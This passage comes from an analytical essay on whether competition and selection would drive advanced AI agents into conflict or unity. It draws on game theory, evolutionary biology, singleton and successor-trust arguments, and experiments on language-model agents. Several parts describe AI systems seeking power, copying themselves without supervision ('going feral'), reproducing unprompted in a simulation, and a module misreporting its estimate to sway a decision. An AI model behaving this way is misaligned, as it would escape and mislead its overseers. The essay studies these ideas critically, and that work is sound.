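- a hawk averages −3*h* + 4(1 − *h*) = 4 − 7*h*;
- a dove averages 0*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 − 2*h*.

Hawks leave more offspring than doves when *h* is below 0.4 and fewer when it is above, so the population settles at 40% hawks. Two hawks then meet in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of encounters, and every animal averages 1.2 per encounter. An all-dove population would average 2, but it can't last because a single hawk born into it would get 4 from every encounter.

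The payoffs have the same structure as in the game where A and B each insisted on 60 stars or yielded, but these animals don't need any beliefs about their opponents. The fights continue because hawks leave enough offspring.

Intelligent players could change several of the game's assumptions. Suppose their rule is to fight for the prize if they reach it first and give way if they reach it second. If each is equally likely to be first, they average 2 and never fight. A hawk among them would get 4 when it came first and −3 when it came second, for an average of only 0.5, so hawks couldn't spread. The rule doesn't require much intelligence, as long as both players can tell who came first.

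Agents could also arrange to meet their own kind more often. If more than two in seven of an agent's meetings are with its own kind and the rest are random, hawks die out because they fight each other too often. Agents that copy themselves might live mainly among their copies, which would favour doves.

Greater power could also make the game more violent. If agents learn to repair themselves so well that an injury lowers an agent's payoff by only 3, two hawks can each expect 0.5 from a fight, which is better than the 0 a dove gets by running away, so the whole population becomes hawks. Every meeting is then a fight, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.5. If an injury instead lowers the payoff by 100, only 4% of the population are hawks and fewer than one meeting in 500 is a fight.

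The Hawk–Dove game shows that selection can sustain harmful conflict without anyone intending it. But this result depends on the players being unable to recognise each other, agree on a rule or draw lots, and powerful agents could probably do all three.

### Gaining by harming others

When room is limited, an agent can take over by having more offspring than its rivals, even if it has fewer than it could have had. Suppose two agents on a planet each own 10 units of resources, and one spends 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other's. It now has 9 and its rival has 7. If they then fill the planet with copies in proportion to their resources, the attacker's share of the population is 56% instead of 50%, even though it has fewer resources than before.

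Harm of this kind works best when there are few rivals. If *N* equal agents share the planet, an attack raises the attacker's share only if the victim loses more than *N* − 1 times as much as the attacker. With two agents, the victim just has to lose more than the attacker. With a hundred, the victim has to lose more than 99 times as much, because most of the benefit goes to the 98 agents that stayed out of it. Selection would therefore favor spite more in a world divided between a few very powerful agents than in a crowded one.

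How far the copies can travel also matters. Suppose many planets each have two agents, and every spiteful agent uses up 1 unit of its own resources to destroy 3 units of its neighbour's.

| | Peaceful neighbour | Spiteful neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **A peaceful agent keeps** | 10 | 7 |
| **A spiteful agent keeps** | 9 | 6 |

If no one can leave its planet, spiteful agents gain relative to their peaceful neighbours and spite spreads. If copies can settle on any planet, selection depends on how much each agent has in total. A peaceful agent always has 1 more than a spiteful one with the same kind of neighbour, so spite dies out when pairs form at random. Easy travel between stars would therefore work against spite.

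An agent could do this kind of harm by calculating when it would benefit. But selection could also produce agents that want to harm others for its own sake, since they would behave the same way without having to calculate. Such spite narrows the bargaining range, and it might persist after the conditions that produced it are gone.

### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply to a 2023 argument by Dan Hendrycks that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: there will be many systems, they will differ, new ones will resemble old ones, and the more successful will spread. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, with altruism evolving only in special circumstances. Hendrycks therefore expected the most influential AIs to become selfish and seek power, even if their developers didn't want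 this. They could also evolve far faster than animals, because a generation of software can be very short.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. The outcome of selection depends on who or what decides which individuals reproduce. Selfishness usually helps in the wild, where nobody decides, but breeders get roughly what they select for. That isn't necessarily safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

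Boudry and Friederich argue that deception doesn't explain how selection would make a machine selfish, because a machine that hides its selfishness from its designers must already be selfish. For selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers managing to select against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. They concede that AI systems could "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision, and they think the danger would be grave if those systems then competed for resources. But they also think that intelligent machines might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

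For agents with nobody above them, foresight is the most important part of the reply, but it has a weakness. If one agent breeds gentle successors and another breeds successors that grow as fast as possible, both are using foresight, but the second agent's descendants still take over. Foresight ends selection only if the agents agree on what to breed, or if one of them can impose its choice on everyone.

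There is some experimental evidence that selection can shape AI agents that are unaware of it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of one language model slightly different instructions and set them the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In another, they paid 1 for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were a reworded copy of a highly profitable survivor's. For comparison, they ran a version without payments, in which they removed agents at random. They repeated each version ten times.

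| Rule | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens written, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No payments, random removal | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The changes without payments were not statistically significant, so they may have been due to chance. When agents were charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. Agents that write out more of their working are more accurate but are charged more, so selection against length was also selection against accuracy. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and were not told the rules.

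This supports the claim that selection can work against what everyone wants. It is weaker evidence about powerful agents, which might notice what was happening and respond. The agents also didn't interact, so they couldn't fight or cooperate.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a repeated donation game over ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and gave advice to the newcomers. Cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those built on GPT-4o, although both groups were selected for success in the same way. The experiment had no comparison group, so the changes might have come from how new agents made up their strategies rather than from selection.

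*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that language models in a simulated world reproduced without being told to, and that some took more risks than others. The paper interprets this as an intrinsic drive, but the models could equally have been imitating the human writing they were trained on. Either would be enough for natural selection if offspring inherited their parents' habits.

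### Copying a goal without error

An agent that cares about its goal has good reason to prevent its descendants from evolving away from it, and this is much easier in software than in biology. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that copies its parameter file makes an exact copy and so can't evolve. Small models can evolve if each one trains its offspring instead, because training introduces errors that the offspring inherit. Most errors that have an effect are harmful, so selection tends to reduce the error rate. In living things, chance and the resources needed for accuracy keep that rate above zero, but a language model could reduce it to zero.

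A tiny rate of copying errors can still matter over a very long time. If the goal changes in one copy in a million, 37% of lines of descent still have the original goal after a million generations. If it changes in one in a trillion, 99.9999% do.

Accuracy of this order need not take many resources. Suppose an agent stores three copies of its goal and follows the majority, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being damaged. The majority goes wrong only if at least two copies are damaged, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the probability is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. Living cells also correct copying errors. Boudry and Friederich report that DNA copying gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but proofreading and repair generally reduce the final rate to one in ten billion or less.

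These figures describe a single line of descent, and a large population has many. If a trillion agents each make one copy per generation for a million generations, they make 10¹⁸ copies. About three million of those copies would have a changed goal with three stored versions of the goal, and about ten would with five. Most changes would probably disable the agent, and the unchanged majority could hunt down any changed agents that survived.

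So blind mutation doesn't look like a serious obstacle to preserving goals. Exact copying prevents new kinds of agent from appearing, but it doesn't stop selection among the kinds that already exist. In the example at the start of this section, the fastest-growing kind would still take over even if every agent copied itself perfectly. An agent that only copied itself exactly would also never improve.

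### The price of checking successors

To become more capable, an agent may have to build a successor that thinks differently than it does. It then has to check that the successor wants the same things, which could be difficult if it can't follow the successor's reasoning. An agent that just wants powerful descendants, whatever they care about, can skip most of this checking.

Suppose skipping the check lets careless agents grow 1% faster per generation. If the two kinds start out equally common, careless agents will outnumber careful ones by about 21,000 to 1 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰) after 1,000 generations. The descendants of careless agents are also likely to have many different goals, which gives selection new variation to act on. On this account, perfect copying is possible but uncompetitive, and competition keeps shaping goals however intelligent the agents become.

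The calculation is right, but it depends on the advantage lasting. If agents reach the physical limits of technology after 100 generations of redesign, they can copy their best design exactly from then on. The careless agents' lead would then be 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 to 1, which would leave careful agents with more than a quarter of the total.

Careful agents can also check a design once and then copy it any number of times, so checking takes a smaller share of their effort as their numbers grow. If a check takes the work of 1,000 agents for one generation, it uses 10% of that generation's effort in a population of 10,000 but only 0.1% in a population of a million. This saving would be smaller if agents had to adapt to each new place they settled, because each local design would need its own check.

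The calculation also leaves out a disadvantage of carelessness. The descendants of careless agents may want different things and have to guard against each other, which copies that share a goal don't need to do. If they spend even 1% of their resources on this, their advantage disappears. Rivals in the Tullock contest spent half of the prize on arms, so a careless line that didn't learn to cooperate could easily lose more this way than it had saved.

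All this makes permanent competition over goals less likely than the 21,000 to 1 ratio suggests, but doesn't rule it out. Nobody knows how much of its resources an agent would need to check a much more capable successor. If checking always took a noticeable fraction of them, and there were always better designs to find, careful agents would keep falling further behind agents that didn't check.

### Imitating a ruthless rival

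Agents with different goals could compete equally well if those that grew slowly imitated those that grew fast. An agent that wants art and an agent that wants paperclips both need energy, computers and defences. The one that wants art can spend nothing on art for now, grow as fast as its rival, and spend its share later. If every agent did this, selection would favour patience and skill but not any particular ultimate goal.

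Imitation requires a goal that can wait. An agent that uses 1% of its growth factor for art in every generation falls behind as fast as the agents that devoted resources to checks. An agent that values art must also wait until its holdings are secure. If a growing rival is always nearby, it may never be safe to start using resources for art, so the agent would keep its goal through imitation but never act on it.

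Some strategies also destroy what the imitator wants. Suppose A wants stars to keep burning, while B only wants to expand as fast as possible and uses up every star it reaches to launch faster ships. A can't copy this strategy without defeating its own purpose. If B values speed for its own sake, it also has no interest in a treaty that would slow both down. Agents that refuse to lie or threaten, or that have to protect something fragile, face a similar problem.

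How much A would lose depends largely on physics. No ship can travel faster than light. If A's ships travel at 99.9% of light speed and B's at 99.99%, B's finish a journey of 1,000 light years about 11 months earlier. B therefore wins only the stars that both could reach at almost the same time. A might need to burn very little of each star to launch its ships, and could keep the rest. This assumes that whoever reaches a star first can hold it. If attack is easier than defence, B can take A's stars later, and A has to keep turning stars into weapons for as long as B exists.

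Imitation probably works for a wide range of goals, but not all. Some ruthless goals might give the agents that hold them a lasting advantage, and the other agents would have to prevent anyone from acquiring those goals or accept the loss.

Perfect imitation and exact copying would preserve whatever goals the agents started with, including opposed ones, so they wouldn't bring peace by themselves. If A and B disagree about a star, faithful copying makes it more likely that their descendants will still disagree about it a million generations later. Ending selection would stop competition from producing new conflicts and give the parties stable goals to bargain over, but their existing goals would still conflict, leaving the same problems of commitment and division.

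### Larger units

Competition has also produced a great deal of cooperation. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that human values aren't arbitrary. It traces them to the Malthusian competition behind all complex life, in which populations grow until resources run short. If that is right, harsh competition can produce agents that value friendship and fairness as well as victory.

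The history of life also provides an argument against permanent struggle. Genes came together in chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies. Biologists call such changes **major evolutionary transitions**. Individuals that once reproduced separately came to reproduce mainly as parts of something larger, and they now compete with each other much less.

Shared descent explains part of this. An animal's body grows from one cell, so its cells have nearly identical genes. A skin cell that dies protecting the body loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because the same genes survive in the eggs or sperm. It also helps that an animal usually has two versions of each gene, and each normally has an even chance of getting into any particular egg or sperm. Neither version can improve its odds against the other by much, so both leave the most copies if the animal has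 many offspring.

Honeybees limit conflict within the colony even though their interests differ. A queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. On average, a worker shares half of her genes with her own son, a quarter with the queen's son and an eighth with a half-sister's son. Each worker would therefore gain most by laying eggs herself, but gains more when the queen lays them than when another worker does. Workers eat one another's eggs, so few workers' sons survive. This requires no central authority, because each worker benefits from policing the others.

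Powerful agents could use the same methods, and some might find them easier. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of particular people's brains. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert and productive, make a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Many of the productivity gains depend on the copies not objecting to this. Competition would therefore favour groups of copies that cared more about a common purpose than about their own survival, much as worker bees serve their colony.

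Identical copies of an agent don't automatically have a common purpose, since each may want the last loaf for itself. They need a goal that all of them can share, such as more art or more paperclips. Selection could favour such goals because groups that shared them would waste fewer resources on internal conflict.

In *The Second Superintelligence*, Tyler expects the trend towards larger cooperative units to continue until all life belongs to a single organism. That organism would have no competitors and wouldn't reproduce, so natural selection between organisms would end. In the examples from nature, however, conflict decreased inside each new unit but continued between units. Bodies compete with other bodies, and ant colonies go to war with other ant colonies.

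Tyler thinks the first superintelligence will probably spread everywhere before it has a serious competitor. If two appeared at about the same time, he expects they would have incompatible goals and each would try to eclipse the other. The universal cooperation he describes would therefore come about mainly because one agent had won.

Competition between units also helps explain why each unit holds together. A colony whose workers fight each other is likely to lose to one whose workers don't. A single organism that filled the universe would have no outside rivals, so something other than competition would have to keep it united.

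## Whether a single ruling mind would be free of conflict

An agent with no rivals has nobody to fight. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a **singleton** as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

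A singleton would act as the court that A and B lacked in the prisoner's dilemma over the star. If it fined anyone who grabbed the star, both would share it. Bostrom expects it could also stop arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. He also notes that some technologies, such as encryption, could make central control harder.

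Bostrom's definition of a singleton doesn't require everyone to agree. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic whose citizens pursue very different goals. Bostrom (1998) wrote in an early email that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind". It might not even have a ruler, since a moral code whose followers favoured each other could qualify if it spread to everyone and coordinated them well enough. Opposed goals and some rivalry could therefore continue under a singleton, as they do between citizens who sue each other or run for the same office, provided it kept them from turning into war.

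An agency that can't control its own parts isn't a singleton by this definition, so the question is whether a singleton could exist and last. Bostrom thinks good enough surveillance and mind control might make one permanently stable.

### Tivy's case against the singleton

Tivy argues in Palladium that no singleton could last. His argument has five premises:

1. A successful value system changes the world until its own concepts no longer fit. Americans had a clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, but its success has made the idea ambiguous.
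2. A large mind needs specialised parts. It also has to build and compare rival ways of life, such as industry and self-replicating nanotechnology, because it can't judge them on paper.
3. These parts acquire interests of their own. Armies, spy agencies and cities compete for resources even if they agree on ultimate values.
4. Without an outside enemy, nothing makes the parts cooperate, so each tries to become independent. The wars that follow destroy any value that doesn't help someone win.
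5. The mind can't prove that it will stay united, because results such as Gödel's and Löb's theorems seem to prevent any consistent reasoner from fully modelling itself.

Tivy concludes that an agent that takes over the world will lose both its unity and its values.

Obsolete concepts could change a mind's goals without dividing it. Suppose a mind wants stars to keep burning and then learns to rekindle dead ones. It has to decide whether rekindled stars count. The mind stays united if all its parts reach the same answer, but distant parts might reach different ones.

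Specialised parts needn't be agents, either. A heart pumps blood without plans for the rest of the body. Tivy's rival ways of life are a harder case, because somebody has to build and run them. But a single mind could give each one a planet for a fixed period and compare the results, much as a firm tests two prototypes. This would lead to political conflict only if the builders cared which design won.

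The main weakness in Tivy's analogy between minds and states is that a state consists of people who already had goals of their own. An admiral who asks for more ships may sincerely think the country needs them, but a bigger navy also brings the admiral rank and prestige. The designer of a mind could instead build parts that care only about the success of the whole.

Still, the designer would have to get this right. Suppose a mind has 10 units of material to divide between a ship's engines and its shields, and the ship's value is the product of the two amounts. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. An engine module whose goal is the best ship will request 5 units, but if it was trained only to produce the best engines, it will request all 10, which would leave nothing for the shields and make the ship worthless. Designers might train the module this way because engine performance is easier to measure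 than one module's contribution to a ship. So the parts of a designed mind could acquire separate interests, but Tivy gives no reason why they must.

Parts of a mind that want the same thing have a reason to cooperate even without an outside enemy, though such enemies help hold human coalitions together. Having no rivals also makes unity easier to maintain. An agent that uses a tenth of its resources to check its own parts may fall behind competitors that check theirs less, but a singleton has no competitors and could keep up the checks for as long as it liked.

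### The same goal and different knowledge

Parts of a mind with identical goals can still disagree about what to do. *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?*, a question posted online, describes hypothetical agents that merge their goals, specialise, and then can't follow each other's expertise. They even disagree about the boundaries between fields. The post leaves open whether they would settle disputes any differently from agents with different values.

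Suppose a plan will gain a mind 100 stars if it works and lose it 100 if it fails. Module M puts the chance of success at 0.9 and module N puts it at 0.2. Then

- the plan is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 stars to M;
- the plan is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60 stars to N.

If each module thinks the other is competent, they may be able to agree without explaining themselves. Suppose both started at even odds and then gathered independent evidence. M's evidence favours success by 9 to 1, and N's favours failure by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 4 in favour of success, a probability of about 0.69. The plan is then worth about 38 stars, so both modules want to go ahead. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents who start with the same beliefs can't go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge.

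A lasting disagreement therefore requires different starting beliefs or doubts about the other's competence. M and N then behave much like agents with different goals, because agents choose by multiplying probability by utility, and a difference in either can change the choice in the same way. They may even have a reason to lie. If the mind averages their estimates, it gets 0.55, values the plan at 10 stars and goes ahead. N can stop the plan by reporting 0 instead of 0.2, which lowers the average to 0.45.

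If M were sure of winning a struggle, it would override N whenever the struggle used up fewer than 80 stars. If N were sure of winning, it would override M whenever the struggle used up fewer than 60. But facts can settle their dispute, unlike a dispute between opposed goals. Suppose a trial that uses up 5 stars would show whether the plan works. M expects 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 from running the trial first, which beats going ahead at once. N expects 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15, which beats giving up the plan. Both prefer the trial, and they will agree on what to do afterwards whatever the result.

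If M and N can't run a trial, they can compare their records as forecasters or follow a rule about who decides. Economists use the word "team" for a group whose members share one goal but have different information. If the members start with the same beliefs, they rank the possible rules in the same order, so they can choose one before they specialise. M and N are most likely to fight over a decision that is urgent, irreversible and unlike any they have faced before, especially if they never agreed on a rule.

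### Orders that arrive too late

In a large enough mind, distance also keeps the parts from sharing what they know. A signal traveling from Earth at the speed of light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Crossing the galaxy takes about 100,000 years. Getting a reply takes twice as long. An outpost on the far side of the galaxy therefore has to make almost all of its own decisions.

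Thinking faster makes communication delays matter more. For a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, waiting ten minutes for a message would be like waiting 19 years. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, and even that would be like waiting more than 18 hours. The faster a mind thinks, the smaller the region in which it can act as a single mind, unless it slows down to let its distant parts keep up.

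Local decisions can cause miscoordination without causing conflict. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example in which a single agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, learns that it is in the second round, and chooses again. Two green choices earn it $10, two red ones earn it $5, and one of each earns it nothing. If the agent assigns probability *g* to having chosen green in the first round, it expects to earn 10*g* dollars from green and 5(1 − *g*) from red, so it prefers red when *g* is below one third. It may therefore choose red twice and earn only $5, even though it makes both choices itself. An agent that planned both choices together would choose green twice. Distant outposts can likewise avoid miscoordination in any situation they planned for before they separated.

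Outposts would find it harder to know whether the others have stayed loyal. If an outpost 1,000 light years away rebels and sends ships at 99.9% of the speed of light, the ships will arrive only a year after the news does. So each outpost may want standing defences against the others, as two rivals at peace do, unless it is very confident that they all still want the same things. A singleton this large couldn't enforce its rule from the centre, so it would need enforcers everywhere, and the rest of the mind would have to trust them.

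Bostrom allows for several singletons in the universe if they are too far apart to affect each other. The parts of one galaxy are close enough to affect each other, but a single order spanning the galaxy could still break up into several long before anyone at the centre found out.

### Trusting a successor

A mind also has to trust the versions of itself that it builds, whether as outposts or upgrades. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes an agent as tiling itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. Each version has to be able to trust that the next will keep its goals.

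In the simplest setting, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. Demski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for such an agent:

1. The agent wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and also acts only on proofs of safety.
2. The successor will be in situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check its actions one by one.
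3. The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that any action these axioms prove safe really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove this for a particular action only if they already prove that the action is safe.
5. So the agent can't give the successor general approval. It can vouch only for actions whose safety it could prove anyway.

This is the **Löbian obstacle**. The agent can avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor would then have to give its own successor still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the last.

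*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then has to approve only particular judgements, rather than vouch for every judgement the successor might make. In a self-improving machine, this could mean that the machine can't change some of its code. Each outpost could carry a copy of that code, but it would never improve.

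Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is true and whose beliefs are consistent, but who don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in this logic. This weaker self-knowledge is a drawback, and removing the obstacle doesn't in itself show that a successor deserves trust.

An agent could also reason without certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a reasoner that makes estimates and revises them when it encounters new arguments. If it learns that a good argument for a claim exists, it can raise its estimate without seeing the argument. According to the paper, such a reasoner could plausibly trust itself, because obstacles like Löb's theorem don't seem to apply.

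Demski and colleagues prove theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts its future self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that future self, given the chance. They show that under certain assumptions an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In their strongest result, the agent doesn't have to know what it will do later, only what rule it will use to decide.

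The assumptions are demanding, though. Each modification can change only one future choice. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax the assumption about judging future choices. If the agent's error has a bound, modifying itself can look better than leaving itself alone by at most that bound. The paper argues that a learning agent's average error would shrink to zero, but only under further assumptions or if the agent keeps exploring. But Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn by exploring whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because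 it will never have seen all the consequences.

Nobody has proved that an agent with limited computing power can trust a more intelligent successor. In the project proposal *seeking collaborators*, Demski writes that the existing results are still very theoretical and that he knows of nobody else from the earlier effort who is still working on the problem.

Tivy takes the failure to prove that a successor will be loyal as a sign that a stable, unified mind is impossible. But the lack of a proof doesn't mean that the successor will rebel, and a mind could act on a high probability of loyalty, as people cross a bridge without proof that it will hold. Tivy also claims that self-reference defeats schemes such as two AIs reading each other's code and each proving that the other will cooperate. Two FairBots do this successfully because of Löb's theorem.

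### Cancer and selfish genes

If a mind has a vast number of parts, it may not be enough for each part to be probably loyal, because a few will probably go wrong. Living bodies have the same problem with cancer. A mutation can let a cell keep dividing when it should stop, and its descendants inherit the mutation and crowd out their neighbours. This can happen without any disagreement about goals or facts. Most tumours die with the body, but one cancer of dogs spreads between animals when they mate and has outlived the dog it started in by thousands of years.

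Genes can also bypass the mechanisms that normally keep them cooperating. A male mouse with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype often passes it to 90% or more of his offspring instead of half, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. The t haplotype persists even though mice with two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile.

Bodies suppress these rebellions in several ways. Cells repair their DNA, stop after a limited number of divisions, and kill themselves if the damage is too great. Immune cells destroy some of the cells that escape these controls. Selection favours genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress a cheating gene, because they share the harm it does. And each new body grows from a single cell, so it normally doesn't inherit its parents' tumours.

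A ruling mind could copy these methods. Its parts could shut themselves down if they failed a check, and it could limit how often they copied themselves. It could also regularly replace them with copies of a verified original, although this would erase whatever they had learned. Unlike evolution, it could plan its defences in advance.

But a body only has to hold together long enough to reproduce, and a species survives even though many of its members die of cancer. A singleton has no others of its kind to take over if it fails, so it would have to contain every serious rebellion for as long as it wanted to rule. Some of its parts would have to keep guarding against the rest, which would use resources even if no part ever rebelled.

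## Experiments on ability and conflict

If private information and unreliable promises are the main obstacles to a settlement, removing either should reduce fighting. History is a poor test of this, because real crises tend to involve several obstacles at once.

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) had people bargain in a laboratory under conditions that separated the effects of private information from those of being unable to commit to a deal. Players fought much more often when power was going to shift and they couldn't commit to a deal. When power was shifting, also having private information made no significant difference. Quek found a similar commitment problem in Japan's decision-making just before the Pacific War.

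This supports Powell's view that something other than ignorance must explain many wars. But an effect that isn't significant may be too small for the experiment to detect, and we can't infer from the finding how much private information matters when the balance of power is stable.

Quek varied people's situation but not their ability. Experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots, can vary ability too, because the models come in weaker and stronger versions.

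### Reasoning models and a common pot

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60% and the group's members shared it equally. If all seven agents are in one group, each token an agent contributes returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to that agent, so each agent earns most by contributing nothing.

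At the start of each round, agents also chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and one without rewards or punishments. A reward moved one token from one agent to another. A punishment used up one of the punisher's tokens and destroyed three of the victim's. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everybody contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't make promises or build reputations.

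| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

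Most rows average five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one each. All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. People in a similar experiment in 2006 contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

One of o1-mini's written explanations was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct under the rules of the game. The result is therefore what theory predicts for players that care only about their own tokens and can't make binding agreements. It doesn't show whether the same models would reject an agreement they could enforce.

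The comparison within o3-mini shows the opposite pattern, with more reasoning effort going with larger contributions but lower earnings. At high effort, the contributions alone would have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens a round. The agents earned 37, less than if nobody had ever contributed. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, so the missing tokens must have gone on punishment. One run is weak evidence, but it illustrates how agents can spend more on enforcing cooperation than they gain from it.

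The models also differed in many ways besides reasoning. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, but so did GPT-4o, which contributed more than any of them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story for two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and found much the same behaviour.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models that were told to cooperate and lost nothing by helping, so incentives can't explain why some of them didn't help. More capable models sometimes helped less than weaker ones. The models' private notes often described the task as a competition. Models that understood the task but withheld help responded to tiny rewards for helping, while models that had trouble carrying it out did better with an explicit procedure. If a tiny reward is enough to change a model's behaviour, its reluctance to help can't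 have been very strong. These failures resemble a bad habit more than a conflict between wills.

### The chance of another round

Whether players benefit from cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely they are to meet again. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied that likelihood in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. In their game, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two copies each of an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model played against two copies each of ten classic strategies. After each of five phases, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them.

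One of the classic strategies is Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for ever. Suppose the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, so that it lasts ten rounds on average. Always cooperating with Grim Trigger then brings 3 × 10 = 30, while always defecting brings 5 once and then 1 in each of nine further rounds, or 14. If the chance of ending is 75%, a match lasts only 1⅓ rounds on average. Cooperating then brings 4, and defecting brings about 5.3. (These figures ignore the experiment's limit of 30 rounds per match.)

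| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperating or defecting against Grim Trigger | How often Gemini cooperated, basic and advanced | How often OpenAI's model cooperated, basic and advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 or 14 | 63%, 85% | 81%, 88% |
| 25% | 12 or 8 | 47%, 77% | 80%, 87% |
| 75% | 4 or 5.3 | not run, 2% | not run, 96% |

The advanced models cooperated more than the basic ones when matches were likely to be long. When matches were short, the advanced Gemini model almost stopped cooperating, while OpenAI's model cooperated more than it ever had. OpenAI's model had died out by the third phase. By the end, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a strategy that always defects on its first move held the other eight. Most of their meetings must have given each side a payoff of about 1 instead of 3.

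Greater ability seems to have helped Gemini follow its incentives, which encouraged cooperation in some tournaments and discouraged it in another. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the basic models never played the shortest game. Even the advanced models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are weak by present standards.

In the last tournament, Gemini and OpenAI's model played against a player that chose at random, a program that tries to work out its opponent's strategy, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. All three language models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini became more cooperative because it recognised that its opponents could reciprocate and punish. A simpler explanation is that Gemini faced fewer players that defected first.

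Deadlines also mattered in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the one they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

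Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation represented accidents by sometimes replacing a leader's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 went as far as tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of games without one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

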